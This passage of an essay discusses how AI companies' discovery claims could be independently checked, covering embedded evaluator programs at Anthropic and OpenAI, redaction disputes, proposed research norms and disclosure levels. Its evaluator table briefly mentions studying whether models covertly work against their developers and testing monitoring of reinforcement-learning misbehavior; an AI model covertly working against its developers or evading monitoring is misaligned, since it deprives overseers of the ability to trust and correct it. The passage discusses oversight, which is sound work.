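*ONY* also gives companies a reason to disclose their methods, because the court protected authors who had described theirs accurately. A company that announces a success rate but hides how it chose the problems has a weaker claim to that protection. But the decision concerned lawsuits between competitors and doesn't settle what the FTC or SEC may do.

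### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies can also give outsiders access voluntarily. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Syzov, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because it can end METR's access, while a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

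OpenAI announced its own program a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The table gives the main terms of both companies' programs. "Alignment" means how far a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on what it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto a report, but can remove information in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
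| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may request the removal of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings, mainly to monitor and fix training | OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with a later test of its monitoring planned | OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay |
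| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts only six weeks. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that it accepts no payment from OpenAI. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

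Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026), safety researchers said the program fell far short of that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the four choices but agrees that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and looks to him much like a contractor's.

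Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit, but it would make less sense for a false claim about a discovery, which a company could correct the same day.

### What METR could and couldn't publish

METR's first results show that an evaluator with access can discover things outsiders can't. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and a higher true figure was considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative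 than "less than two".

The public wording was true but incomplete, and outsiders couldn't have known this because they couldn't read the private report. Company announcements of discoveries need to be checked by someone who can see the unpublished material behind them.

Readers still couldn't examine most of the evidence for METR's broader conclusions. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know that something is missing.

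Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from this assessment. That right covered much more than the preset categories the company had described three weeks earlier, so the assessment may have had separate terms. The stated reason is also hard to judge, because slowing a rival's progress might make AI development safer but would also help Anthropic's business.

SE Gyges had already argued, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), that METR is too small and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges also points out that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority. This last objection is the most serious because it would also apply to a more distant evaluator. METR's criticism of Anthropic's wording suggests that it is willing to embarrass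 Anthropic, but one report isn't enough to tell what METR would do if its access were at risk.

### Extending the arrangements to discoveries

The existing agreements would need to cover research claims before evaluators could check a proof or a biological finding. METR would also need to bring in specialists in the relevant field, because its staff are experts in testing AI models. METR's own staff could judge whether the company had accurately reported its prompts, failures and human help.

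Evaluators would also need to be free to publish findings about unreleased models. OpenAI's October manuscripts came from such a model, so Transluce's current terms would prevent it from reporting on them at all. A narrower restriction could protect technical secrets while letting an evaluator confirm that the model had tried about 4,000 problems.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to Mowshowitz's account of its terms. If an employee said that a colleague had given the model a hint, and OpenAI didn't confirm it, Apollo would have to find the hint in the logs before publishing the claim. It could still report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

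Auditors investigating a complaint like Mestre's or Buckmaster's would also need access to training data and customer records, with strict limits to protect other customers.

The agreement would also need a deadline. If an evaluator had, say, two weeks to comment, the company could publish when the time ran out and state that the review was incomplete. Without one, a busy evaluator could hold up a result indefinitely, or a company could blame the evaluator for its own delay.

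### A proposed code and its exceptions for dangerous information

In July 2026, Navaie of Lancaster University proposed eight principles for AI safety research in the paper *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The paper doesn't address mathematical or biological discoveries, but several of the principles would suit them.

One principle is that the strength of a claim should match the evidence, a test that the title of Anthropic's announcement about DNA repeats arguably failed. Another is that researchers should disclose any access to models, data or computing power that someone repeating the work wouldn't have, such as OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath solutions.

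Navaie also calls for independent verification of major safety claims. In his pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie coded the papers alone and treats the results as only indicative, but they suggest that alignment researchers disclose limitations far more often than they report outside checks.

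A lottery would select some high-stakes claims for outside verification, so that a company couldn't steer reviewers toward its best work. The same method would suit OpenAI's October release. Exploratory work would have lighter requirements, mainly that researchers label conjectures, track uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest.

Some information is too dangerous to publish. If Claude had found a practical way to break the NIST curves, for example, immediate publication could have helped attackers forge digital signatures. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure: full publication, publication with redactions, sharing with vetted outsiders, and delayed release. A committee would choose the level after recording:

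- who could misuse the information, and how
- how likely and serious the harm would be
- whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it
- which level of disclosure applies
- when to reconsider the decision

The members would sign a public notice stating what kinds of material they had withheld and when they would review the restriction. Anyone could challenge it, and at least half of the second committee would have to be new.

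This would have improved on *Nature*'s explanation for publishing AlphaFold 3 without its code, in which the editor mentioned biosecurity without naming a danger. The public notice might also have left the danger out, but someone would have had to write it down and sign the decision.

The procedure has weaknesses. The lead researcher sits on the committee, and a company's safety team can sometimes replace the outside expert. Navaie also uses the same four levels for dangerous information and trade secrets. It would be better to make a company say which it is protecting, because a trade secret is a much weaker reason to hide a flaw in a scientific claim.

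### The costs of mandatory review

Outside review took about two weeks for the unit distance proof and up to 30 days for Yang–Mills. That delay is tolerable for one important theorem, but if the law required the same review for all 722 October manuscripts, clearing the queue could take years.

Review also creates opportunities for leaks, like the rumor that led OpenAI to work on the Millennium problems. Evaluators who already work inside a company under confidentiality rules add less risk of a leak than new readers, but they may not know the subject well enough to review the result on their own.

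In a small field, some of the best reviewers may work for a competitor. A competitor with the power to block publication could stall until its own proof was ready, so reviewers should be able to publish their objections but not veto a release.

Mandatory review could also lead companies to publish less, and Ioannidis's study suggests that many AI start-ups can do business without publishing papers. As Navaie notes, a laboratory that accepts extra checks alone bears costs that its competitors avoid. Navaie proposes requirements from journals, funders and regulators, and spending 5% to 10% of safety-research budgets on attempts to refute important claims. Journals and funders have limited influence over AI companies, but government agencies that buy AI products have more.

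A US law requiring official approval before anyone could publish a proof would probably violate the First Amendment, because courts rarely let the government block speech in advance. A law requiring companies to describe their evidence after making a claim would be easier to defend, at least for claims that promote a product.

A disclosure rule could follow the example of the Workado order. A company that advertised an AI model's discovery could have one day to post its prompts, the number of problems it tried, the human help involved and the checks not yet done. This wouldn't delay the announcement or let rivals block it. Posting these details wouldn't show that they were true, so someone with access would still have to compare them with the company's records, as METR did with Anthropic's private report.
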